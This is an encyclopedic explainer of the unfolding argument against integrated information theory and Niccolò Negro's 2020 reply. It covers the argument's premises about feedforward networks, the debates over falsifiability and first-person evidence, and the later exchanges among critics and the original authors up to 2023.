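# Niccolò Negro's Reply to the Unfolding Argument Against Integrated Information Theory

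## The 2019 argument that integrated information theory is false or untestable

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a scientific theory of consciousness, which here means experience of any kind, such as hearing a violin or having a dream. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the first version in 2004 and has revised it several times since. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts act on one another as a single whole, and its behavior, however clever, does not settle whether it has experiences.

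In May 2019 four researchers, most of them at the Swiss university EPFL, published *The Unfolding Argument*. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argued that IIT is either already false or outside science, and that the same is true of every "causal structure theory", their name for a theory on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, list several replies to the paper, including the philosopher Niccolò Negro's from 2020.

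### From axioms to Φ

Neuroscientists who study consciousness usually start from the brain and ask which of its processes accompany experience, whereas IIT starts from experience itself. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, begin with five axioms, which are properties that they take to be true of every conceivable experience and that anyone can check by introspection. They match each axiom with a postulate, a requirement on the physical system behind the experience. "Physical" here means only having cause-effect power, the capacity to take and make a difference, which an experimenter can establish by manipulating units and observing what follows.

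| Axiom | What it claims about an experience | Matching postulate |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the one who has it | The system must have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | It is this experience and no other | The system's present state must select a specific cause and effect |
| Integration | It is one whole: nobody sees the left side of a room separately from the right | The system must act as a whole, irreducible to separate parts |
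| Exclusion | It has a border, and contains what it contains | A definite set of units must do this, neither more nor fewer |
| Composition | It has a structure: a hand, a book, the hand lying on the book | Subsets of units must have causes and effects that can overlap |

The 2019 paper criticizes an earlier version of the theory, which *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) set out under slightly different headings. The integration postulate matters most for what follows because it leads to Φ (phi), which measures how far a system is more than its parts.

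To calculate Φ, one starts with a set of simple units in a given state and works out how that state, unit by unit and combination by combination, constrains what the set could have been doing a moment ago and what it could do next. One then cuts the set in two, replacing the signals that cross the cut in one direction with noise, and measures how much the pattern of constraints changes. Φ is the smallest change that any possible cut produces. If some cut changes nothing, Φ is zero, and according to IIT the set is not a single thing that could be conscious. Where candidate sets overlap, only the set with the highest Φ counts. Its Φ gives the quantity of experience, and its pattern of constraints gives the quality, such as the smell of ham rather than the sight of a cat.

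Oizumi and colleagues illustrate this with two circuits of two elements each. In one, a light detector switches on a memory element, which feeds back and makes the detector more sensitive. This circuit has a Φ of 1 and is minimally conscious, according to the theory. In the other, the detector drives an output element that sends nothing back, so the theory implies that the circuit has no experience. The same reasoning applies to every feedforward network, in which signals pass one way only. Its first layer has no causes inside the network and its last layer has no effects there, so one can always cut against the direction of the signals without losing anything. Doerig and colleagues state the rule that Φ is always zero in feedforward systems and always above zero in recurrent ones, which contain feedback loops.

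The 2019 argument's other main target is recurrent processing theory. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), Victor Lamme argued that when an image reaches the eye, a first wave of signals runs forward through the visual areas in roughly a tenth of a second. On his account, this sweep is unconscious, although it already extracts shape, colour and even faces. Experience arises when higher areas send signals back and the areas begin to interact. Unlike IIT, Lamme's theory has no axioms and no Φ, and its support comes from recordings of neural activity. For instance, feedback enhances activity in the primary visual cortex when people see a figure, and this enhancement disappears under anaesthesia or when a second stimulus masks the first. But under both theories, whether a system is conscious depends on its wiring, and the 2019 argument relies on this shared feature.

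### The same behaviour from different wiring

The argument relies on two mathematical proofs. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989), Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved that a feedforward network with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function from one finite set of numbers to another, as closely as one likes, provided it has enough units. Doerig and colleagues combine this with a 2006 proof that recurrent networks are also universal function approximators. So for any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that turns the same stimuli into the same responses. Doerig and colleagues call replacing the recurrent network with the feedforward one "unfolding".

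To apply this to consciousness research, they treat an experiment as an input-output function. The stimuli are the input, and the button presses or verbal reports are the output. They count direct stimulation of the brain, with electrodes or magnetic pulses, as input too.

A small example shows unfolding at work. The task is to report the parity of a string of bits: 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, 0 if the number is even. A recurrent unit can manage this with one bit of memory. It starts at 0, and at every step its last output loops back and combines with the new bit by the exclusive-or rule (⊕), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match:

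s(t) = s(t−1) ⊕ x(t)

Given the input 1, 0, 1, the unit goes from 0 to 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, then to 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, then to 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, so its answer is 0.

Now lay the same steps out in space. The first layer of a chain takes in all three bits, computes 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 from the first two and passes the third along unchanged. The second layer computes 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The answer is again 0, and the two devices agree on the other seven three-bit strings as well. By the 2019 paper's rule the loop has Φ above zero and the chain has Φ of zero. (Strictly, the 2014 version of IIT requires at least two units, because one cannot cut a single unit in two. The light detector with its memory element is the smallest safe case.)

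The match breaks down if a fourth bit arrives, because the loop can carry on but the chain needs another layer. Oizumi and colleagues had met the same limit five years before Doerig's paper. They took a recurrent network with a Φ of 0.76 and built a much larger feedforward network with the same input-output behaviour for at least four time steps, by passing each unit's past states down a row of copies. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, also specify a maximum number of time steps, and they accept the consequence that a feedforward system replicating the behaviour of a human brain would pass for one of us but experience nothing. Philosophers call such a system a zombie, and Tononi and Koch call this one "perfect".

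Every experiment ends, so a long enough chain will cover it, and the limit does not obviously weaken the argument. The two sides have always agreed that such networks exist, but they disagree about what to conclude from this.

### Four premises and two ways to lose

Doerig and colleagues set the argument out in four premises, which in close paraphrase run as follows.

- P1: Science relies on physical measurements, and in the case of consciousness these rest on subjective reports.
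- P2: For any recurrent system with a given input-output function there are feedforward systems with the same function, and the other way round.
- P3: If two systems have identical input-output functions, no experiment that relies on a physical measurement can tell them apart, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
- P4: Researchers cannot use brain activity as an indicator of consciousness from the outset, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to find.

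P4 closes a gap left by P3. Anyone who looks inside the loop and the chain can see which one has feedback. But treating feedback as a sign of consciousness requires already knowing that the two go together, and P4 rules out that assumption.

Given this conclusion, causal structure theorists have two options. They can accept that unfolded, feedforward networks can be conscious, in which case the theory is false, since it implies that they never are. Or they can insist that these networks are unconscious even though they pass every test that their recurrent equivalents pass. In that case, Doerig and colleagues argue, the theory is unscientific, because no result could count against it.

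That last step draws on falsificationism, the philosopher Karl Popper's account of what makes a theory scientific. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a scientific theory must make claims about the world that observation might show to be wrong. Popper allowed scientists to rescue a theory after a failed prediction, as astronomers rescued Newton's mechanics by positing an unseen planet and then finding Neptune. But he ruled out rescues that yield no new testable prediction and protect the theory from any possible refutation.

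Doerig and colleagues also describe their result as a double dissociation between Φ and the evidence. High Φ is not necessary for the data, since a network with zero Φ can reproduce everything a waking person does in an experiment. It is also not sufficient, since a network with high Φ can reproduce the behaviour of someone asleep. *The Unfolding Argument*, a 2018 conference abstract by Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, had made the second point with a real case, the knee-jerk reflex, which they described as an unconscious recurrent loop. The 2019 paper relies mainly on networks that one can construct at will.

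### Raising Φ without changing behaviour

Unfolding reduces Φ to zero, but an appendix to the 2019 paper shows how to raise it instead, using a device with enormous Φ. The idea comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, from 2014. Certain simple mathematical structures, such as large regular grids of exclusive-or gates, can have arbitrarily high Φ while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such systems would be conscious, as Aaronson reported with some amazement in *Giulio Tononi and Me*.

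Take a feedforward network that computes some function F, and split it at a middle layer, so that the first half computes f_α and the second half f_β. Insert the high-Φ device after the first half. The device transforms whatever it receives by some function g. As long as g never sends two different inputs to the same output, it has an inverse, g⁻¹, and because feedforward networks are universal approximators, one of them can compute that inverse. Put it directly after the device, and the whole becomes

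f_β ∘ g⁻¹ ∘ g ∘ f_α = f_β ∘ f_α = F

where each function applies to the result of the one on its right. The scrambling and the unscrambling cancel, so the behaviour is what it was before. Φ does not cancel. The feedforward parts contribute none, so Doerig and colleagues assign the whole network the Φ of the device, which can be as large as one pleases. They leave the detailed calculation of Φ aside at this point and rely on IIT's own treatment of feedforward parts.

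The same method works for the content of experience. Suppose a feedforward network takes part in a binocular rivalry experiment, in which each eye receives a different picture and the viewer sees only one at a time. One could insert a recurrent network whose structure, according to IIT, amounts to smelling ham, and cancel its effect downstream. The system would then report seeing a cat while, if IIT is right, it smells ham. If the inserted network instead amounted to seeing a cat, the report would be correct, but only by coincidence.

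### The implant, the robots and the charge of circularity

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the recurrent sound-processing areas of someone's brain with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same trains of nerve impulses as the old tissue did, so the rest of the brain works as before. The patient still claims to enjoy the sound of rain, and every hearing experiment gives the same result as before the operation. A causal structure theorist must either say that the patient no longer hears consciously, which no experimental finding would support, or give up the theory. The example assumes that the brain's sound processing can be isolated from everything else. Doerig and colleagues concede that this may be false, in which case they would unfold the whole brain.

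Doerig and colleagues also describe two small robots with identical input-output functions, one with Φ above zero and one with Φ of zero. A defender of IIT may reply that the second robot is unconscious whatever it reports. But experiments give the same results for both robots, so they cannot support this reply. Doerig and colleagues argue that the only reason to believe that just the first robot is conscious is that one already believes IIT, which is circular.

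The problem grows when several theories dismiss the feedforward robot. Defenders of recurrent processing theory can do so just as firmly, and so can defenders of each of the several rival formulas for Φ, since the axioms do not fix a unique one. With no experiment to distinguish between them, each theory ends up with its own notion of "consciousness".

*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, also from 2019, makes a similar argument. Unfolding preserves only a system's inputs and outputs, but this paper describes feedforward systems whose internal state transitions also correspond one to one with those of their supposedly conscious counterparts. It argues that the only basis for denying the feedforward systems consciousness is the assumption that physical feedback is the right translation of the unity people find in experience.

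Some philosophers hold that science can link first-person reports to brain states without explaining why the link exists. Doerig and colleagues reply that this will not help a causal structure theory, because infinitely many causal structures are compatible with exactly the same reports.

### Which theories escape, and why Φ may work anyway

The argument is meant to favour functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in relation to inputs, outputs and other mental states. In a simplified example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong, a desire for it to stop, and wincing. On this view, anything with a state in that role is in pain, whatever it is made of. The logical form of behaviourism, an older view, leaves out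 inner states and holds that to have a toothache is just to be disposed to moan and rub one's jaw.

Doerig and colleagues' main functionalist example is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it for many other processes to use. Its proponents usually describe the workspace as a heavily recurrent network at the front and sides of the brain, but broadcasting does not require recurrence. In the paper's toy model, two feedforward networks, one for each of two senses, send their results to a long chain of layers, each of which copies its contents to the next. Other networks can read the information at any point along the chain. An unfolded workspace is still a workspace, so the theory can treat the recurrent and feedforward versions alike without conflicting with their reports. Doerig and colleagues claim the same for higher-order thought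 theory and predictive processing theory. The argument does apply, however, to any workspace theory that requires recurrence itself. Doerig and colleagues conclude that a scientific account of consciousness has to concern its function and leave aside the wiring behind that function.

This also separates the unfolding argument from the older philosophical argument about zombies. The zombie argument, if sound, also counts against functionalist theories, and a critic can reject it by denying that zombies are possible. The unfolding argument relies instead on unfolded networks, whose existence is a mathematical result. The paper adds a practical parallel from machine learning, where one team reached superhuman scores on Atari video games with a purely feedforward network and another later did so with a recurrent one.

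Measures inspired by Φ do quite well in the clinic, which is awkward for the argument. Nobody can compute Φ itself for a human brain, so researchers use stand-ins. For one of them, the perturbational complexity index, they send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how far they can compress the electrical response. In a conscious brain, the response is widespread and varied. In deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in unresponsive patients, it stays local or becomes stereotyped, and the index falls. Tononi and Koch report that by 2014 the index had fallen this way in every individual tested.

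Doerig and colleagues accept this evidence but explain it by the efficiency of recurrent networks. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on limited energy. Feedforward networks usually need many more neurons than recurrent ones to do the same job, so evolution would tend to favour recurrence. On this account, a waking brain has high Φ because it is integrating a lot of information efficiently, and in humans such processing happens to rise and fall with consciousness. Φ could then be a decent measure of consciousness in people, as they think it already is, without being consciousness itself.

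## Negro's 2020 reply

Negro's (2020) *Phenomenology-first versus third-person approaches in the science of consciousness* appeared online on 11 June 2020, about a year after the paper it criticizes. Negro gives two reasons for rejecting the unfolding argument. First, he argues that theories that start from experience have their own grounds, so they are not circular. Second, he argues that falsificationism does not adequately separate science from non-science, so a theory may be scientific even if no experiment could refute it. Both reasons are compatible with P2, the mathematical claim that every recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent.

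### Where a theory of consciousness should start

"Phenomenology" here means how things appear to the person having the experience. A phenomenology-first approach builds a theory of consciousness from features one finds in one's own experience, then looks for their physical basis. A third-person approach builds the theory from data that anyone can observe, such as reports, behaviour and brain recordings.

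Negro describes the contrast at length in a later paper, *Can the Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness from Consciousness Itself?* (2022), where he calls the third-person approach "experiment-driven". Researchers who follow it look for a neural property that accompanies a certain kind of report and hypothesize that this property underlies the experience. Negro classifies global workspace theory, higher-order theories and Lamme's recurrent processing theory as experiment-driven. IIT is his main example of the alternative, phenomenology-first approach. The two approaches differ in how they build theories, but both need brain and behavioural data to test them.

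P1 and P4 both assume the third-person starting point, on which a person's own experience counts as evidence only once they have reported it. Under P1, science can study experience only through physical measurements that rest on reports, and under P4, brain activity can be used only after reports have established who is conscious of what.

There is a respectable case for this rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a well-known version of it in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). As *Phenomenological Skepticism Reconsidered* summarizes it, scientific theories need data that other people can check, but people who study their own experience rely on private access and end up making statements that nobody can overturn. For example, if one person finds the edges of the visual field rich in detail and another finds them vague, they cannot swap places to see who is right.

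Negro argued against the rule in 2022 by saying that experiment-driven research has reached its own impasse. Researchers disagree about whether being conscious of something differs from being able to report it and reason about it. If a brain area becomes active whenever people say they see a face, the activity may come from seeing the face or from reporting it. Several theories then fit the same data, and each camp interprets the data using its own assumptions. Negro argues that a theorist who starts from experience does not have this problem, because an experience is a datum for the person who has it, whether or not they report it.

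That works for one person at a time, but two theorists who want to compare their axioms have to talk to each other, and so must rely on reports again. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) press this point in their answer to the critics, *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*.

### What supplies the ground

Negro answers the charge of circularity by arguing that belief in IIT comes from experience, which is a source outside the theory. The reasoning goes from experience to the axioms, then to the postulates, then to Φ, and finally to a verdict on the robots. It would be circular only if the theory also depended on that verdict, and it does not.

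Chemists reason in the same way when they learn from ordinary samples that water is H₂O and then deny that some other clear liquid is water. They are relying on their theory of water, but nobody objects because the theory has independent support. How much the comparison helps IIT depends on how strong IIT's own independent support is.

Negro suggests that IIT, in counting experience as support, seems to rely on something like the "acquaintance" view of introspection, according to which people are in direct contact with their own conscious states. He borrows Bertrand Russell's test, by which you are acquainted with a thing if you cannot possibly doubt that it exists. Someone who hears a violin through a wall can doubt that there is a violin, since it may be a recording, but not that there is an experience of hearing one. In most sciences the datum is separate from the thing to be explained,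 as a thermometer reading is separate from a fever, but on this view the two are the same in the case of consciousness.

Usher and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that Negro co-wrote, respond to the objection that people are often wrong about their own experience. They say their method requires only that people are aware of something, not that their beliefs about what they are aware of are accurate.

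This reply does not secure everything IIT depends on. It is very hard to doubt that experience exists, but the axioms go well beyond that, and each further claim, such as that every experience has a definite border, could be mistaken. The philosopher Tim Bayne, who co-supervised Negro's doctoral thesis, has disputed IIT's claim that the features it lists are essential to experience. The move from axioms to postulates is even less secure. It is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the data better than its rivals do, and Negro himself later questioned whether IIT has shown that its postulates are the best explanation.

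The charge of circularity fails, at least as Doerig and colleagues stated it, because a theory needs only some independent support, even if weak, to avoid it. Whether IIT's support is strong enough to justify a verdict about a robot is a separate question.

### The two robots again

An IIT proponent who follows Negro can defend the claim that only the recurrent robot is conscious by starting from their own experience rather than from the robots. The proponent may say that their experience is a unified whole, that integration is the physical property that best accounts for this unity, and that the feedforward robot has no integration.

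The evidence for this has to come from people, because nobody has had a robot's point of view. Usher and colleagues describe how such evidence could work. If you show an awake, attentive person a clear, unobstructed picture, you can infer without asking for a report that the person sees it. You can infer this because you know that you would see the picture in the same position, and because the other person's brain is much like yours. Ordinary experiments rely on the same knowledge. A researcher can take a button press as evidence of experience, and not just of finger movement, only if they already know from their own experience what it is to see something and respond to it. The researcher's own experience is therefore part of the evidence, and P1 leaves it out.

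On this account, a report is good evidence only if there is no reason to suspect a lie, the link between experience and speech or movement is working, and the speaker resembles us in relevant ways, such as brain structure. Some patients with brain damage are conscious but cannot show it, because that link is broken. The feedforward robot fails a different condition, because its wiring is unlike ours. Usher and colleagues add that the cerebellum, a part of the human brain that computes in a largely feedforward way, has no particular role in producing consciousness. They conclude that the feedforward robot's reports deserve less trust than the recurrent robot's.

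A functionalist will ask why it is similarity in wiring that matters, since both robots do what we do despite being made of different material. Studies of human brains cannot easily answer this question, because in humans the feedback and the functions it serves normally occur together.

Usher and colleagues' position on robots is also more cautious than IIT's. They cite Negro's 2020 paper in support of building the science of consciousness on evidence from humans, and they deny that a theory's implications for very different systems are grounds for dismissing it. The robots are then neither a problem for IIT nor a success for it. IIT implies that the feedforward robot definitely experiences nothing, and the human evidence does not justify that much confidence.

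The patient with the feedforward hearing implant is harder to set aside because the patient is human. An IIT proponent can say that the patient's reports of hearing rain are no longer good evidence, since the surgeon replaced the tissue that matters. But the rest of the brain receives the same impulses as before, so the patient will also believe, on reflection, that the rain sounds as it always did. If IIT is right, this belief is false and careful introspection will not correct it, which is awkward for a theory based on introspection.

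### Whether science requires falsifiability

A theory might be well grounded even though no observation could refute it, and falsificationism would exclude such a theory from science. Negro therefore needs his other argument, that falsificationism is not an adequate "demarcation criterion", a rule that separates science from non-science.

The standard objection to falsificationism is much older than this debate and goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem. Nobody tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction O follows from a hypothesis H only together with auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on, about the instruments and the conditions:

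(H and A₁ and A₂ and …) → O

If O turns out false, logic shows only that something on the left is false, and it does not show which part.

IIT claims that consciousness fades when Φ collapses. Suppose we also assume that the perturbational complexity index follows Φ, and that people remember their dreams on waking and date them correctly. Together, the claim and these assumptions predict that sleepers will report no dreams from periods when their index was very low. If one of them wakes and describes a vivid dream, a defender of IIT can give up the claim, but can also decide that the index is a poor stand-in for Φ or that the dream happened later. Scientists make choices like this all the time, and falsifiability alone does not tell them which choice is reasonable.

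The philosopher John Norton objects to falsifiability on different grounds in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*. Proposals that seek scientific status differ in how strongly the evidence supports them, and the conservation of energy is among the best supported. Norton argues that Popper replaced such support with falsifiability because he mistakenly rejected all inductive reasoning. A bolder way to defend IIT's standing is to argue that experiments can test it. Ellia (2021), in a doctoral thesis that Tononi co-supervised, aims to show that IIT can provide an empirically testable solution to the mind-body problem, the question of how mind and matter are related.

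Usher and colleagues replace falsifiability with the standard that the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed in 1970 for judging whole research programmes. Scientists in a programme protect its central claims and adjust the assumptions around them. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and it degenerates if the changes only explain away failures. Usher and colleagues would also count simplicity and fit with background knowledge in a theory's favour.

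Duhem's point is about which assumption to blame when a prediction fails, but Doerig and colleagues object that, with unfolded networks, no prediction ever fails. A better reply is that a theory can have some untestable implications and still be testable. General relativity has implications for the inside of a black hole that no outside observer can check, and physicists accept this because they have tested the theory elsewhere. IIT's supporters can similarly point to clinical results on sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. However, Doerig and colleagues accept these results and explain them by the efficiency of recurrent networks, so the results do not yet favour IIT over a functionalist theory. By Lakatos's standard, IIT would have to predict things that its rivals do not. Whether it can must be judged by its record and cannot be settled in advance by a theorem about networks.

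### What happens to the dilemma

IIT's supporters respond to the unfolding argument's dilemma by denying that feedforward networks can be conscious. Negro's case against falsificationism allows them to do so without making IIT unscientific, so that option is acceptable and the dilemma fails.

His appeal to experience also has some bearing on the charge that IIT is false. If reports alone were enough to establish who is conscious, the feedforward robot's reports would refute IIT. Someone who rejects P1 need not treat them as decisive. But the robot might still be conscious, and then IIT would be false regardless of which account of science is right.

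Negro distinguishes defending IIT's scientific standing from defending its truth. In his doctoral thesis at Monash University, Negro (2022) calls IIT a legitimate effort to explain consciousness but says it faces multiple problems.

Negro's reply helps recurrent processing theory less than it helps IIT. Lamme built the theory from experiments, so its supporters cannot ground it in phenomenology and have to rely on the case against falsificationism and on their recordings.

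### The position behind the third-person method

Negro concludes by arguing that dismissing the phenomenology-first method in favour of a third-person one commits the critics to a position in the philosophy of mind that "has already been challenged". He does not name this position in the paper's abstract, but in 2023 he and his co-authors identified behaviourism as the view closest to the unfolding argument's method.

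Methodological behaviourists, following the psychologist John Watson in 1913, held that psychology should study only what is publicly observable. Logical behaviourism, which philosophers have largely abandoned, equates mental states with dispositions to behave. A famous objection to it is Hilary Putnam's story of "super-spartans", people who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to show it.

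P1 and P4 resemble the methodological form, which one can hold without the other form. Usher and colleagues concede that a researcher could believe consciousness consists in inner functional organization and still use behaviour as the only way to detect it. Doerig and his colleagues describe themselves as functionalists.

Functionalism has also been challenged, for example by the inverted spectrum argument. It describes two people who have the same inner organization and call the same things red, but one experiences when seeing a tomato what the other experiences when seeing grass. If this is possible, function does not determine experience, but many functionalists deny that it is possible. The existence of challenges does not by itself refute either functionalism or IIT.

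Negro's conclusion therefore also needs the premise that whatever the third-person method cannot detect is not part of consciousness. Doerig and colleagues come close to stating this premise when they disregard the wiring because experiments cannot detect its contribution.

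## The exchange between critics and authors, 2020 to 2023

Negro was one of several critics who disagreed about which premise to reject. Usher and colleagues group him with those who object to P1, the claim that science can study consciousness only through measurements that rest on reports. Larissa Albantakis, one of IIT's developers, also objects to P1, as do Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (2020). Tsuchiya and colleagues start from the link, which everyone knows first-hand, between having an experience and reporting it. They argue that studying how reports correspond to events inside the brain can distinguish systems that behave alike. In the blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a functionalist objects that this method still depends on reports.

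Other critics did not dispute P1. In 2021 Marius Usher, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, disputed P2, denying that feedforward networks can robustly reproduce the behaviour of every recurrent network. Johannes Kleiner, of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, had already rejected P4, which bars researchers from assuming from the outset that brain activity indicates consciousness.

Kleiner's 2020 paper formalised the argument mathematically and proved that its premises count against almost all theories of consciousness, not just IIT and similar theories. Kleiner attributed this result to P4 and showed that the argument fails without it. Researchers can use a neural marker of consciousness without assuming the theory under test, for example one that other laboratories have validated on clear cases of waking and anaesthesia. Defenders of P4 can answer that such a marker was itself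 validated using reports.

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalised the problem. Let o be the data from an experiment, pred(o) the experiences that a theory predicts from the internal part of the data, such as a brain scan, and inf(o) the experience that the experimenter infers from the report. The theory fails if

inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

If the system is replaced by one that gives the same report but differs so much inside that the theory predicts an incompatible experience, the inference from the report stays the same, so it must conflict with at least one of the two predictions. If such a substitution is available for every possible report, then either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. Unfolding is one such substitution, and replacing a brain with a computer that imitates its responses is another. Theories that predict experience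 from the reports themselves also have a problem, because no experiment could add anything to what they already imply. Kleiner and Hoel hope for an intermediate relation between predictions and reports, which they call "lenient dependency", but they know of no theory or testing method that has it.

Kleiner and Hoel also answer Negro by name. They argue that a theory built from phenomenology could do without experiments only if it could be derived uniquely from experience, and nobody has derived IIT that way. This is a fair objection to anyone who would decide whether a robot is conscious from IIT's axioms alone. It is a weaker objection to Negro's own position, since he agrees that phenomenology-first theories need to be tested with brain and behavioural data.

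They also don't think that moving from Popper to Lakatos helps. They say that a theory's research programme is degenerating if some available system can always refute the theory. That conclusion seems hasty, because Lakatos judged programmes by their record of new predictions, and a robot's reports add a failure to that record only if one already trusts those reports.

### The authors' answer in 2022

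The original authors had also published a separate set of criteria for judging theories of consciousness. In *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2021) called the use of purely first-person data the "hottest debate" among those who commented on the criteria. When Herzog and colleagues answered critics of the unfolding argument a year later, they made the main issue whether first-person experience, independent of third-person data, can support a theory.

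They think it cannot, because science relies on measurement and scientists can measure an experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between the two. Usher and colleagues describe them as allowing introspection, provided that people report what they find.

"No-report" experiments look like an exception because the subject does not say or press anything. The experimenter instead infers what the subject sees from signs such as reflexive eye movements that follow a moving pattern. Herzog and colleagues reply that these eye movements are also a public measurement. Usher and colleagues' case of an attentive person looking at a clear picture is harder, because the experimenter infers the experience without any such measurement. Kleiner and Hoel would call this an assumed report. On their account, the experimenter can skip asking what the subject sees only because the subject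 has already shown that they are of sound mind.

Herzog and colleagues also deny that experience can serve as ground truth, meaning a fact established before any data are collected and used to check everything else. They argue that scientists must support theories with data and cannot simply assert that they already have the truth. This argument is incomplete as a reply to Negro, who holds that an experience is itself a datum for the person who has it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether data must be public, and neither has an argument on this point that the other must accept.

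### Does IIT undermine its own axioms?

The 2019 paper had described how to give a network any amount of Φ, and any experience that IIT recognises, without changing its behaviour. Herzog and colleagues conclude that if IIT is true, neither the level of consciousness nor its content has any effect on what a system does. They call this result "dissociative epiphenomenalism", after the philosophical term "epiphenomenal", which describes something that has causes but no effects.

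The critics give the example of a robot wired to smell coffee all the time, whatever it reports. If IIT is true, they say, we may all be in the same position, always smelling coffee and unable to say so. We would all agree that this is absurd, but our agreement would not be evidence against it, since we would say the same things either way. IIT's axioms depend on people's reports of their experience, so anyone who accepts the theory loses the reason for accepting the axioms.

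The claim that consciousness would have no causal power goes too far. A radiator could keep a room as warm as a stove does, but that would not mean the stove has no effect when it is used. In an ordinary brain, the causal structure that IIT identifies with experience helps to produce reports, and damage to it often changes them. The coffee robot behaves normally only because its builder added circuitry that exactly cancels the effects of the coffee experience. An IIT proponent can say that human brains have no such circuitry and that evolution had no reason to build it.

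The proponent still has a problem about evidence, because ruling out the coffee scenario now requires facts about brains as well as introspection. Michel (2021), in *If IIT is true, IIT is false (The Unfolded-Tononi Paradox)*, takes this problem further than Herzog and colleagues did, arguing that believing something and being certain of it are also psychological functions, so unfolding preserves them along with the reports.

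Michel imagines a world of feedforward creatures, one of whom, Unfolded-Tononi, shares all of Tononi's functional states. Unfolded-Tononi is certain that his own experience exists, and he builds IIT on that certainty. Then he examines his brain, finds no feedback in it, and has to conclude from his own theory that he has never experienced anything. In a second story, you enter a machine that randomly either unfolds your brain or does nothing. You come out with the same beliefs either way, so you cannot tell whether you are still conscious. Yet the version of IIT that Michel discusses starts from the axiom that your own experience is the only thing you can be immediately and absolutely sure of. Michel concludes that if IIT is true, it is false, and notes that Murray Shanahan had already made a very similar argument.

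This bears on the "acquaintance" view that Negro suggested IIT relies on. Its defenders can say that a conscious person has an experience that Unfolded-Tononi lacks, and that his mistake does not make the conscious person mistaken. People who are awake may know that they are awake, even though dreamers are often just as convinced. Defenders can also deny Michel's assumption that belief and certainty are purely functional. But Unfolded-Tononi would be equally sure of being acquainted with his own states. So the axiom may well be true of us, but it is hard to see how it keeps the absolute certainty that IIT's proponents claim for it.

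Usher and colleagues' 2023 defence of introspection does not answer this charge, because it covers awareness itself but not beliefs about awareness, such as IIT's axioms.

### A robot run by a simulated brain

Herzog and colleagues also offered a version of the argument without unfolding, which replaces P2 with the premise that a computer can simulate a brain. If a simulation of a person's brain controlled a robot, the robot would respond as the person does in every experiment on consciousness, so no experiment would give a reason to call only one of them conscious.

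The computer's physical structure, however, is very different from a brain's. Simulations usually run on serial machines, which carry out one step at a time, and IIT applies to the hardware, not the program. IIT's proponents accept that a computer could behave just like a person yet have a very different experience, or none. So they face the same choice as before, and this time they cannot avoid it by disputing the mathematics of feedforward networks. Usher and colleagues, who reject P2, grant that the new premise is somewhat less controversial.

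It is less clear that the variant applies to recurrent processing theory. The simulated brain keeps its feedback loops in the software, and a supporter of Lamme's theory might accept these as recurrent processing.

Usher and colleagues reply by citing a famous thought experiment that supports the opposite conclusion. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China acting as the neurons of one brain, sending signals by telephone and connected to sense organs and limbs. This system would behave like a person, perhaps in slow motion, but most of us hesitate to say that it tastes chocolate ice cream when the person would. Block meant this to count against functionalism. Most functionalists remain unpersuaded, and Usher and colleagues say it would be surprising if the opposite argument turned out to be conclusive.

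The two arguments are less alike than this suggests. Block relies on an intuition that the China brain has no experience, whereas Herzog and colleagues claim that nobody could find out whether their robot is conscious, so they need no intuition about it.

### Would functionalism fail the same test?

The main argument of the 2023 paper is that the unfolding argument proves too much. Usher and colleagues begin from a traditional distinction between three levels at which one can describe a system:

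- Behaviour: which outputs the system gives for which inputs. In the parity task, the answer is 1 when the string contains an odd number of 1s.
- Algorithm: the steps that lead from input to output. One can combine the bits one at a time with exclusive-or, or count the 1s and check whether the total is odd.
- Implementation: the physical structure that carries out the steps, such as a loop or a chain of layers.

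P2 says that behaviour does not settle the implementation. Usher and colleagues add that it does not settle the algorithm either. Take any procedure that turns x into f(x), and put two steps in front of it:

y = x + n

z = y − n

Since z equals x, the original procedure can run on z and give the same answer. With x = 3 and n = 5, the system goes from 3 to 8 and back to 3 before it starts the original procedure. This works for any n, so infinitely many algorithms compute the same function. Sorting is a less artificial example, because programmers have many methods for putting the same list in order.

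Functionalism ties a mental state to the algorithm that produces the behaviour. If behaviour is the only evidence that counts, no experiment can distinguish two systems that behave alike but use different algorithms. Functionalist theories would then be false or unscientific for the same reason that IIT supposedly is. Doerig and colleagues, who proposed the unfolding argument, are functionalists, so Usher and colleagues take this as a sign that the argument is flawed.

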